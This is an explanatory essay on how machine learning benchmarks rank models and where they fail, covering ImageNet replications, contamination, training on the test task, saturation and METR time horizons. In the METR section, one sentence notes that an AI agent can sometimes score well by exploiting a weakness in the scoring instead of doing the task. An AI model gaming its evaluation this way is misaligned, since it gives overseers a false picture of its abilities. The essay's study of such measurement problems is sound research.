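where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is a floor that no increase in size will get below, and researchers estimate $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ from experiments. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have about a fifth less loss above the floor.

Because such curves have held across many orders of magnitude, a developer can train several small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it. This gives researchers a prediction that may turn out wrong, which a leaderboard cannot give them. If the loss at the end of a training run is well above the curve, the engineers have a reason to look for a fault or for something new.

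Scaling laws only partly fill the gap. They describe a pattern without explaining it, much as astronomers could predict eclipses long before they knew about gravity. Nguyen reports that researchers still revise the laws' exact form. The laws also predict a model's loss, not which questions it will answer correctly. A company can use a scaling law to decide how large a model to train, but it needs other tests to find out what the model is good for. Nguyen also suspects that scaling has made explanation seem less urgent, because adding data and computing power has improved models more dependably than understanding them has.

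### The case for open competition

Hardt's defense of benchmarks doesn't depend on how researchers come up with their methods. He borrows the slogan "anything goes" from Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who denied that science follows a fixed method. According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about his group's work, researchers have always experimented freely, and the benchmark is the only mechanism that moderates them. Others will adopt a new method that scores well even if it rests on a hunch or a doubtful analogy with the brain, and nobody has to refute the reasoning behind a method that scores poorly.

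Hardt accepts nearly all of the critics' claims, including that benchmarks narrow research, encourage gaming, repeat social biases and often predict real-world performance badly. He replies that if progress in AI is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked. The progress is certainly real, but Hardt himself calls this argument an observation made in hindsight, and it doesn't show whether another arrangement would have worked as well.

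In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, attributes the success of benchmarks to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and setting open challenges with a public ranking. Where researchers have all three, they can repeat another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing, and see whether the score improves. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility".

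Donoho's evidence comes from fields where one practice is missing. Some scientists share data and code but have no challenge, so nothing draws many people to improve the same score. The Netflix competition had data and a challenge, but the teams did not have to share their programs widely. In clinical medicine, researchers may publish a prediction task and their algorithms while the patient records stay private. He says progress is noticeably slower in such cases. But he does not measure its speed, and medicine differs from image recognition in many other ways, so these comparisons make his explanation plausible without testing it.

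Donoho also makes the bolder claim that deep learning was not essential. Competitions had already brought face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance with older techniques. He says later work has found a more explainable design that could have matched AlexNet's jump in 2012. If so, the method that won the ImageNet contest was one of several workable approaches, and its later success came from billions of dollars of investment. This supports his case for competition, but it also makes winning a contest weaker evidence that a method is better than anything else people might have developed.

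Recht (2025), in *Metascience of Pull Requests*, agrees that machine learning has thrived on these practices and complains that too few people study why. He also points out that even when a company publishes a model's parameters, outsiders can learn only a limited amount from experimenting with it, because they do not know what data it was trained on. Donoho's description therefore fits the ImageNet years better than the present, when the leading companies keep their training data and much of their code private.

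### Crowding on a few datasets

The critics have data too. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers in 133 research areas, such as face recognition. To measure how unevenly the papers in an area used its datasets, they borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

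$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j} x_j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets and $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. An area where one dataset has 70 uses and three others have 10 each has a coefficient of 0.60.

That was also the median across areas in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. They also found that datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Many areas relied on datasets made for other purposes. For example, only 7.5% of papers on generating images used datasets made for that task.

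Kuhn thought that scientists made progress by working on a few problems in great depth, so the crowding would not have surprised him. Koch and colleagues call some concentration necessary and healthy, because a community can only learn whether a benchmark is good by using it heavily. Large datasets are also expensive, and some need private records that few institutions hold. Language research was a partial exception to the trend, with more new datasets and less borrowing, so a field can rely on benchmarks without as much crowding as in computer vision.

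Concentration is harder to defend in face recognition, where eight datasets dominated. Four of them had no funders other than companies, the US military or the Chinese government. The makers of two had withdrawn them, one after serious ethical violations. Police forces were using the technology by then, and earlier audits had found racial and gender bias in many of the standard datasets. When research is concentrated on a few datasets, a fault in one affects a large part of the field, though concentration does little harm if the datasets represent the problem well. The study ends in 2020, so it cannot show whether the rise in concentration continued once general-purpose language models took over.

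### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues tested whether different methods would have won if researchers had picked different tasks. They used benchmarks that combine several tasks into one score, such as SuperGLUE, which averages eight tests of language understanding. They took the results of about 55 models and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight, six different models came first, and the top three places were filled in nearly 60 different ways.

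They found similar instability elsewhere. On a benchmark of 19 visual tasks, a different model won each of three broad groups: natural photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and the structure of scenes. Rankings on a single visual task put roughly four in five pairs of models in the same order as the overall ranking. On the Long Range Arena, which tests models on very long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks that they list.

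Some of these changes in ranking matter less than they seem to. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design, the Transformer, and a small change in the test will reorder models that are nearly equal. A user who took the second-best model might have lost very little. Hardt can also reply that ImageNet rankings carried over well to other image datasets, though he concedes that benchmarks made of many tasks lack this stability.

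A more serious problem is that the choice of tasks can favour a whole type of model. By Dehghani and colleagues' count, seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, ask how two pieces of text relate to each other. This suited transformers, which have a built-in mechanism for comparing parts of their input. Dehghani and colleagues also checked every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed an improvement to such language models, and all of them had used GLUE. Reviewers expected to see GLUE scores, whether or not the benchmark suited the idea.

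### What a single rule discards

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend this worry from models to ideas. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", which describes a trait that evolved for one function and later served another. Bones in the jaws of early mammals, for example, became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also come to serve a new purpose, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look unpromising. They argue that a field with one rule for success gives up some of these ideas too early.

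Lotfi and colleagues cite the decline of neural networks around 2000, when support vector machines scored better. Another of their examples is translation, where researchers had published neural approaches by 1997 but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. This was partly because new approaches had to compete with years of accumulated tuning and software. They also cite the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim better results than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference, yet it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

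All three ideas survived, and the conference accepted the 2014 paper. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation. Until computers were fast enough, the low scores of neural networks were also accurate, so it was reasonable for most researchers to work on something else. The examples are therefore good evidence that useful ideas can be delayed, but they cannot show how many were lost altogether. An abandoned idea has no later success to identify it by, so the full harm is almost impossible to estimate.

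Lotfi and colleagues recommend modest changes. They would keep benchmarks but add other ways to judge research, protected venues for work that cannot be compared on a leaderboard, and longer grants. Diaz-Rodriguez wants a larger change, in which researchers would state an idea about how a system works, say what pattern it predicts in a real model, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. This would give machine learning more of the failed predictions that Kuhn's anomalies depend on. But reviewers would have to judge whether an idea is interesting and an experiment fair, which is slower and less certain than comparing two scores. Experts may also be unwilling to criticise one another, which is partly why DARPA introduced its competitions.

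### Do benchmarks settle arguments?

Campolo calls benchmarks powerful tools for resolving disputes. He thinks conflict is usual in AI research, and prefers the term "normalizing research" to Kuhn's "normal science" because peace has to be continually maintained. On his account, once researchers accept a benchmark, they set aside their theoretical disagreements and compete on the score. He compares this with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which, under political pressure, adopted cost-benefit analysis to protect itself from outsiders who distrusted its judgement.

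The speech competitions fit this description well. Such an arrangement can be productive, since researchers on electricity also stopped arguing about foundations after Franklin and got a great deal done as a result. But Franklin's theory had given his opponents a reason to change their minds, while a high score gives researchers a reason to change their methods even if they still disagree about foundations.

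The old disagreements have come back. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both helped to create modern neural networks, and LeCun kept the MNIST leaderboard. Nguyen reports that Hinton believes large language models understand language as people do, while LeCun has said that current systems are not as smart as a household cat. Although the two would easily agree on a model's score, decades of shared tests have not resolved their disagreement.

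### Can learning be free of theory?

Some enthusiasts see the absence of theory as a virtue, because the data can then "speak for themselves". Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this the theory-free ideal and argues that nobody could achieve it. She starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's observation that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. To predict new cases from past ones, we have to assume something about how they are related. Even counting several mornings as instances of the same event requires a concept of a sunrise.

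The "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning prove a related point. Suppose a program must label three new images, each of which is either a 3 or an 8. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If we treat all eight as equally likely, every strategy gets an average of one and a half images right, whatever the program learned from earlier examples. A program can beat that average only if some sets of answers are more likely than others and its design happens to suit the more likely ones.

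Andrews finds such assumptions at every stage, from posing a problem and collecting data to building and evaluating a model. Her example of using them well is AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its success on a famous benchmark owed a lot to its designers' use of biology. They gave it comparisons of related proteins, because two parts far apart on the chain that tend to change together in evolution may touch in the folded protein. They also gave it the known structures of similar proteins.

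Andrews uses "theory" broadly, for any background knowledge or concept of the subject, so her argument does not show that AI researchers secretly share a theory like the one Newton's followers shared. Two teams can enter the same contest with opposite assumptions. A defender of benchmarks can fairly say that this is the point of a contest, since the scores show which assumptions suit the data. But the scores cannot show whether the dataset's builders made good assumptions about which categories to use, what to leave out and which answers to count as correct, because every competitor is scored against those assumptions.

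## When do rankings of models hold up, and when do they fail?

Researchers who adopt the top-ranked model on a benchmark assume that it would also rank first on other data. Statistical theory supports that assumption only under conditions that AI researchers have routinely violated. The assumption has mostly held for image classifiers anyway, but it is much less safe for language models.

### How much use a test set can take

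The bound from learning theory that justifies using a test set to evaluate one model also applies to comparing many. It is a form of Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. With 10,000 test items, one model's score falls within about 1.4 percentage points above or below its expected score, with 95% confidence. If researchers choose 1,000 models before seeing any test results, the margin that holds for all of them at once is still only about 2.3 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Researchers can therefore use one test set to compare a great many models, provided that they choose all of them in advance.

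Researchers usually look at which models scored well on a test and build the next one accordingly. This can make scores far more misleading than suggested by error bounds that assume models are chosen independently of the test results. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, learning only the total score of each. About half the sheets score slightly below 50%, and the contestant reverses every answer on those. The sheets now average about 50.4%. If the contestant then answers each question by majority vote among the 1,000 sheets, the resulting sheet scores about 60%, although the contestant would still get about 50% on new questions.

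When each model may depend on all the earlier scores, the upper limit on the gap between a model's test score and its expected score grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of models and $n$ the number of test items. For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, that limit is about 32 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Reducing it to two points would take about 2.5 million test items.

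Rankings are somewhat more reliable than scores, because an unusually hard batch of images lowers everyone's score. Suppose two classifiers each get about 75% of 10,000 images right, and one leads by a single point. If their mistakes were unrelated, the margin of error on that lead would be about 1.2 points, and the lead could easily be luck. But classifiers tend to fail on the same images. If the leader is right on 300 images that its rival gets wrong, and wrong on 200 that its rival gets right, the margin of error is only about 0.4 points. Comparing classifiers on the same images therefore reduces the effect of luck in the choice of images, but it doesn't correct for one team having tuned its classifier to the test more than the other.

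By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same public ImageNet pictures for most of a decade. Critics of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people compete on it. If the law applied to ImageNet, the latest classifiers should have done especially badly on new pictures, because they had benefited from the most tuning.

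### ImageNet with new pictures

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet they took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. They then paid online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given object. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers stood in for the students who had labelled the original pictures. The new test sets had 10,000 and 2,000 images. These are some of the ImageNet results:

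| Classifier | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Classifiers' accuracy on new test sets fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet loss with about five years of progress, and random sampling error could explain only about one point of it. Yet the ranking hardly changed, and the few shifts were mostly between classifiers with nearly equal accuracy.

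The later classifiers lost the least accuracy on the new images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Goodhart's law. Tuning might still have inflated every score on the old test sets by about the same amount, which this comparison could not detect. Recht and colleagues say that ruling this out would probably require new images drawn at random from exactly the same source as the old ones.

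"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" gives slightly harder images as the more likely explanation for the lower scores on its new test. To check this, the researchers assembled three versions of the test from the same pool of Flickr photographs, all correctly labelled. The versions differed in how readily online workers had agreed that a photograph showed the object. Classifiers scored about 2 points higher than on the original test when an average of 93% of workers had selected each image, and about 12 points lower when 73% had. That 14-point difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet networks they tested. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how readily workers agreed about the images, which few people reading a leaderboard would think to ask about.

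This cannot be the whole explanation, though. The same workers selected the original ImageNet pictures 71% of the time, almost the same rate as for the version on which accuracy fell by 12 points. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt propose a related cause for such drops, which is that people who choose pictures by looking at them tend to keep stereotypical ones. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did much worse on a collection that Shirali and Hardt built by searching captions instead.

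### Why the order survived

Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why so much reuse of the test set did so little harm. The first draws on the Ladder, a method for running competitions in which the leaderboard shows a new score only if it clearly beats the record. Contestants then learn very little from failed attempts, which makes it harder to tune their models to the test set. Researchers may follow a similar rule without meaning to, since they mostly copy record-breaking methods and ignore the rest. The second is that the networks were similar. Researchers trained them in similar ways on the same pictures, and on CIFAR-10 many of them made the same mistakes. If so, researchers were in effect choosing among far fewer models than the number of papers suggests. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

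They also give a simple model of how a harder test can lower every score and leave the order alone. Each classifier $j$ has a single number $s_j$ for its skill, and each image has a number for its difficulty. The more a classifier's skill exceeds an image's difficulty, the more likely it is to be right. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

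$$\text{accuracy}_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. A new test set changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but whichever classifier has more skill still comes out ahead.

The model fits the table quite well. PNASNet's original accuracy of 82.9% corresponds to a position of 0.95 on the bell curve, and AlexNet's 56.5% to 0.16. Subtracting the same third of a unit from both positions gives predicted accuracies of 73% and 43%, very close to the 72% and 44% the networks scored on the new images.

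Recht and colleagues present this only as an illustration, but it shows that a ranking is stable only if a single kind of skill accounts for most of the difference between models. If models have several skills in different proportions, a new test may depend more on some of those skills and rank the models differently.

### ImageNot

The new ImageNet pictures closely resembled the old ones, so the experiment could not show whether the order would hold on very different data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset about the same size as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it. None of its 1,000 categories, such as cleats and batter, are in ImageNet, which has 147 categories for kinds of dog. A program chose the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with definitions of the categories, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.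 Salaudeen and Hardt trained a neural network to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from, and it was right 97% of the time.

They then took nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They knew which ranking to expect and could have kept adjusting the settings until it appeared, so they limited in advance which settings they could change and gave every design the same tuning budget.

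The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but on both datasets the best design was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet. This result is about network designs, whereas Recht and colleagues studied networks already trained on ImageNet. The result suggests that researchers could have made much the same discoveries about network design with another large dataset, even a badly labelled one.

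The nine designs were famous milestones, and most such designs became famous by clearly beating earlier ones, so their ranking was more likely to hold. The order of nearly tied designs was less stable. When Salaudeen and Hardt blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test pictures, the top two designs swapped places on both datasets. They also warn against treating their result as evidence about what scores measure, and what a stable ranking shows about ability is a separate question.

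Image rankings also have limits. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected improved labels for ImageNet's test pictures. Accuracy on the old labels closely tracked accuracy on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers it tested, but less closely among the stronger half. Several classifiers agreed with the new labels better than ImageNet's own labels did. At that point, a higher score on the old labels may partly reflect reproducing their mistakes. Rankings also vary more among models that learn from pictures paired with text. *LOVM* (2023) found that the order of these models changed from dataset to dataset, so their order on ImageNet was a poor guide to their order elsewhere, especially for unusual images and for tasks other than classification.

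*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) tested how well a ranking of 21 speech recognition models on 50 languages would hold up on new test sets. It simulated 5,000 such sets by redrawing the speakers at random, and 201 of the 210 pairs of models kept their order in at least 97.5% of them. When it redrew the languages as well, only 183 pairs did. The less certain pairs were never more than four places apart, so the broad order held either way. The lower figure is more relevant to someone working with a language outside the 50, but margins of error usually reflect only the redrawing of speakers.

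### Contamination

Everyone who competed on ImageNet could train on the same pictures. Language model developers choose their own training text and often keep it secret, so training may have prepared their models very differently for the same test.

The most obvious problem is contamination. A model that would otherwise get 70% on a test will score about 73% if it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, which ranks it above a better model that scores 72% without memorising any. Contamination that affected every model equally would inflate the scores but do less harm to the ranking.

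Developers can search their training text for exact copies of test questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several ways contamination can escape such a search. For instance, someone may have paraphrased the questions or used a benchmark to create another dataset that never repeats its wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more careful check, which compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-copies and similar meanings. Such a check is much harder to run on the enormous body of web text on which developers first train a model.

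According to *Position*, a 2025 paper on the overlap between training and test data, most language models have no public statistics on this overlap, and people outside the company that built a model can't measure it directly without the training data.

### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a model's score without showing it any test questions, by training it on questions of the same type. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers do it when they mix questions and answers into the training text, or when they choose web pages for training by checking which ones raise benchmark scores. This is not cheating, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage but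 which the organisers never tried to ban.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 "base" models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, that developers had not yet trained to act as chatbots. It divides them at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention training models on data relevant to benchmark tasks. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

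Every model then received the same extra training and was tested again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which left no significant difference between the two groups. The average model moved 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21 places.

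Another experiment makes memorised test questions an unlikely explanation for the MMLU results. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored without showing the model a list of options. The scoring program compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and picks the highest. Newer models had no significant advantage on these tests. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with the options listed, the newer models did much better than the older ones. When they scored MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' lead nearly vanished. The newer models had mainly become better at choosing from listed options, and did not necessarily know more.

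The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems presumably teaches a model some mathematics as well as exam technique, so the newer models may have been better at mathematics before this training, even though the scores were equal after it. Anyone who wanted to use one of the models without further training would have been right to choose a newer one. But the result does undermine the inference that the newer models' developers had found a better way to build models in general.

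Goodhart's law seems to fit this case better than it fit ImageNet. Competition changed how developers trained their models, and it changed some models much more than others, which disturbs a ranking.

### Giving every model the same preparation

If unequal preparation is the problem, preparing every model the same way may solve it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks on subjects from grammar to medicine. They first ranked the models on each benchmark without further training. Then, for each benchmark, they trained a copy of every model on the benchmark's own training examples and ranked the copies, 1,464 in all.

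To compare two rankings, they used a statistic called Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For the unmodified models, the average over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.52. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so two typical benchmarks disagreed on the order of roughly 440 of them. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had an agreement of only 0.55. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with older benchmarks such as MNIST, where rankings had carried over well to Yadav and Bottou's reconstructed test digits.

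After the extra training, average agreement rose to 0.76, which means about 220 disagreements. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks and reached 0.84 for the two mathematics benchmarks. The scores also came closer to fitting Recht and colleagues' model, where each system has a single level of skill. One underlying factor now accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

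The extra training seems to have uncovered differences that already existed between the models, rather than making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before this training by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, perhaps because such training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

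Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. The method cannot always be used, because companies do not always let outsiders train their models and many newer benchmarks come without training examples. The study also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as training that failed to improve many of the models, so 0.76 may be slightly too high. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), researchers made some progress on the shortage of training examples by replacing them with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at the time of the test, which again brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

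Which ranking is better depends on what it is for. A company that plans to train a model further for its own use should care about how models rank after that kind of training. Someone who will use a chatbot as it comes should care about how they rank before it, even if some models rank higher because they were already trained on the kind of task being tested.

### Combining tasks into one ranking

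Language models can attempt almost any task, so developers test them on many, and leaderboards often combine the results. If a leaderboard averages each model's ranks across tasks, adding or removing a third model can change the order of two others.

Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, and B beats A on the other two. A has the better average rank. Now someone adds a weak model, C. On the first three tasks the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A. C never comes first, and no result of A or B has changed, but B now leads:

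| Model | Average rank without C | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | – | 2.6 |

C changed the result because it finished between B and A on the last two tasks, which made A's defeats there look worse.

Economists know this as a voting problem, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for combining rankings can avoid it entirely. His theorem, which *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009) restates, applies when there are at least three candidates. It considers voting systems that always produce a consistent ranking, put one candidate above another whenever every voter does, and order any two candidates only by how voters order those two. The only systems that meet all three conditions always follow a single voter, so a leaderboard that met them would ignore every task but one.

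In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models. He argues that such benchmarks involve an unavoidable trade-off, in which a more varied set of tasks makes the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

Averaging the scores instead of the ranks would avoid this problem, because C's scores don't affect the averages of A and B. But it treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other. If A leads by one point on four tasks and trails by ten on the fifth, B has the better average, even if the gap on the fifth task is larger only because scores there vary more. Changing the mix of tasks can also change the winner, as Dehghani and colleagues found for SuperGLUE. All these difficulties shrink when the tasks rank the models in a similar order, which is another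 reason to prepare every model equally.

A leaderboard can also publish several rankings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) splits comparisons between models by language and type of task. Within these groups, one model in a pair was often much more likely to win than in groups formed at random. Two models that look nearly equal overall may therefore differ greatly for someone who wants technical answers in Japanese.

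### When the leaders can't be told apart

A ranking also loses its value when the top models score almost the same, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it for 60 benchmarks of language models. For each one they compared the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

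Here $SE$ is the estimated sampling error in the difference between the two scores. The index is near 1 when the top five are too close to separate, and near 0 when they are well spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That number depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the sampling error. Some test sets are hundreds of times larger than others, so they use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself to keep the largest sets from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 items and the fifth best 88%. Their formula treats the test as if it had 100 items and gives an index of about 0.8, which is high saturation. If it used all 10,000 items, the index would be practically zero.

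Akhtar and colleagues checked this. When they used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, but the order from most to least saturated changed little. Their study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated also needs some caution, since the number of items is part of the formula.

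Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high in 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend in the saturation index with age was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to be sure, but the result is plausible because a developer can train a model on a type of question without seeing the actual test questions.

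Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, as with MNIST, but it can also reflect faults in the test. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. The analysis found that many of the tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions, so better programming could not raise the score on them.

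Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets and regular changes of questions, among other remedies. One way to keep changing the questions is a dynamic benchmark, whose organisers keep collecting new examples that current models get wrong. But researchers in Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems have proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

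### Measuring progress in human time

Even a perfectly stable ranking cannot show how fast AI is improving. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, argues that a small increase in a benchmark score might reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. To measure how much better one model is than another, researchers need a scale whose units mean something outside the test.

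METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers first record how long people take to complete each task in a large set. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a person an hour, though it may not take an hour itself.

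In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

These capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", in the words of the report's full title, partly because there are too few long tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a model completes nearly all of them, its few failures give little indication of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR therefore has to keep adding many longer tasks, but a single 27-hour task takes a skilled person more than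 three working days.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes how METR's estimate of the speed of progress rose considerably when METR added longer tasks and removed faulty ones for an earlier update. The growth in the post's title, about tenfold a year, means a doubling every 3.6 months. This is close to the November figure, so the faster pace is less likely to be an accident of one set of tasks, though the two sets may well overlap.

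Human performance is becoming less useful as a standard for judging models. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. An agent can also sometimes score well by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task.

The largest gap is in work that no program can check. METR's November report included some tasks of this kind, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises press coverage of the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a time horizon for checkable software tasks does not measure how quickly.

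Models may not improve at the same pace in every subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Automatic checking makes progress in these subjects easy to measure and lets developers train models on huge numbers of problems without anyone marking the answers. Models are therefore likely to improve fastest on the tasks that are measured best.

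Researchers could use other models to judge work that programs cannot check. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points out that such judges are biased in their own favour. Statisticians can correct for this with a small number of human judgements. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

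## What must be true before a score shows an ability?

A benchmark can rank models in a stable order and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Suppose a language model answers 900 of 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions correctly, and its developer concludes that it can diagnose patients. The test involved no patients, so this conclusion depends on assumptions about how exam questions relate to medical work. Psychologists have long faced the same problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They use the term *construct* for the property that a test's makers want to measure, and *construct validity* for the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of it.

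### Scores and assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the psychologists' methods to benchmarks, and summarise the reasoning in one line:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for a list of assumptions, and $I$ for the conclusion someone wants to draw. The conclusion follows only from the scores and the assumptions together. On this view, which comes largely from the testing theorist Michael Kane, a test isn't valid or invalid in itself, because the same score of 90% can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

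To assess a conclusion, a researcher states it exactly, lists the assumptions that would make it follow, looks for evidence for and against each, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka use a 2017 contest to show how much this process can change a conclusion. In the contest, 160 teams used survey data to predict how American teenagers' lives had turned out, including their school grades. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

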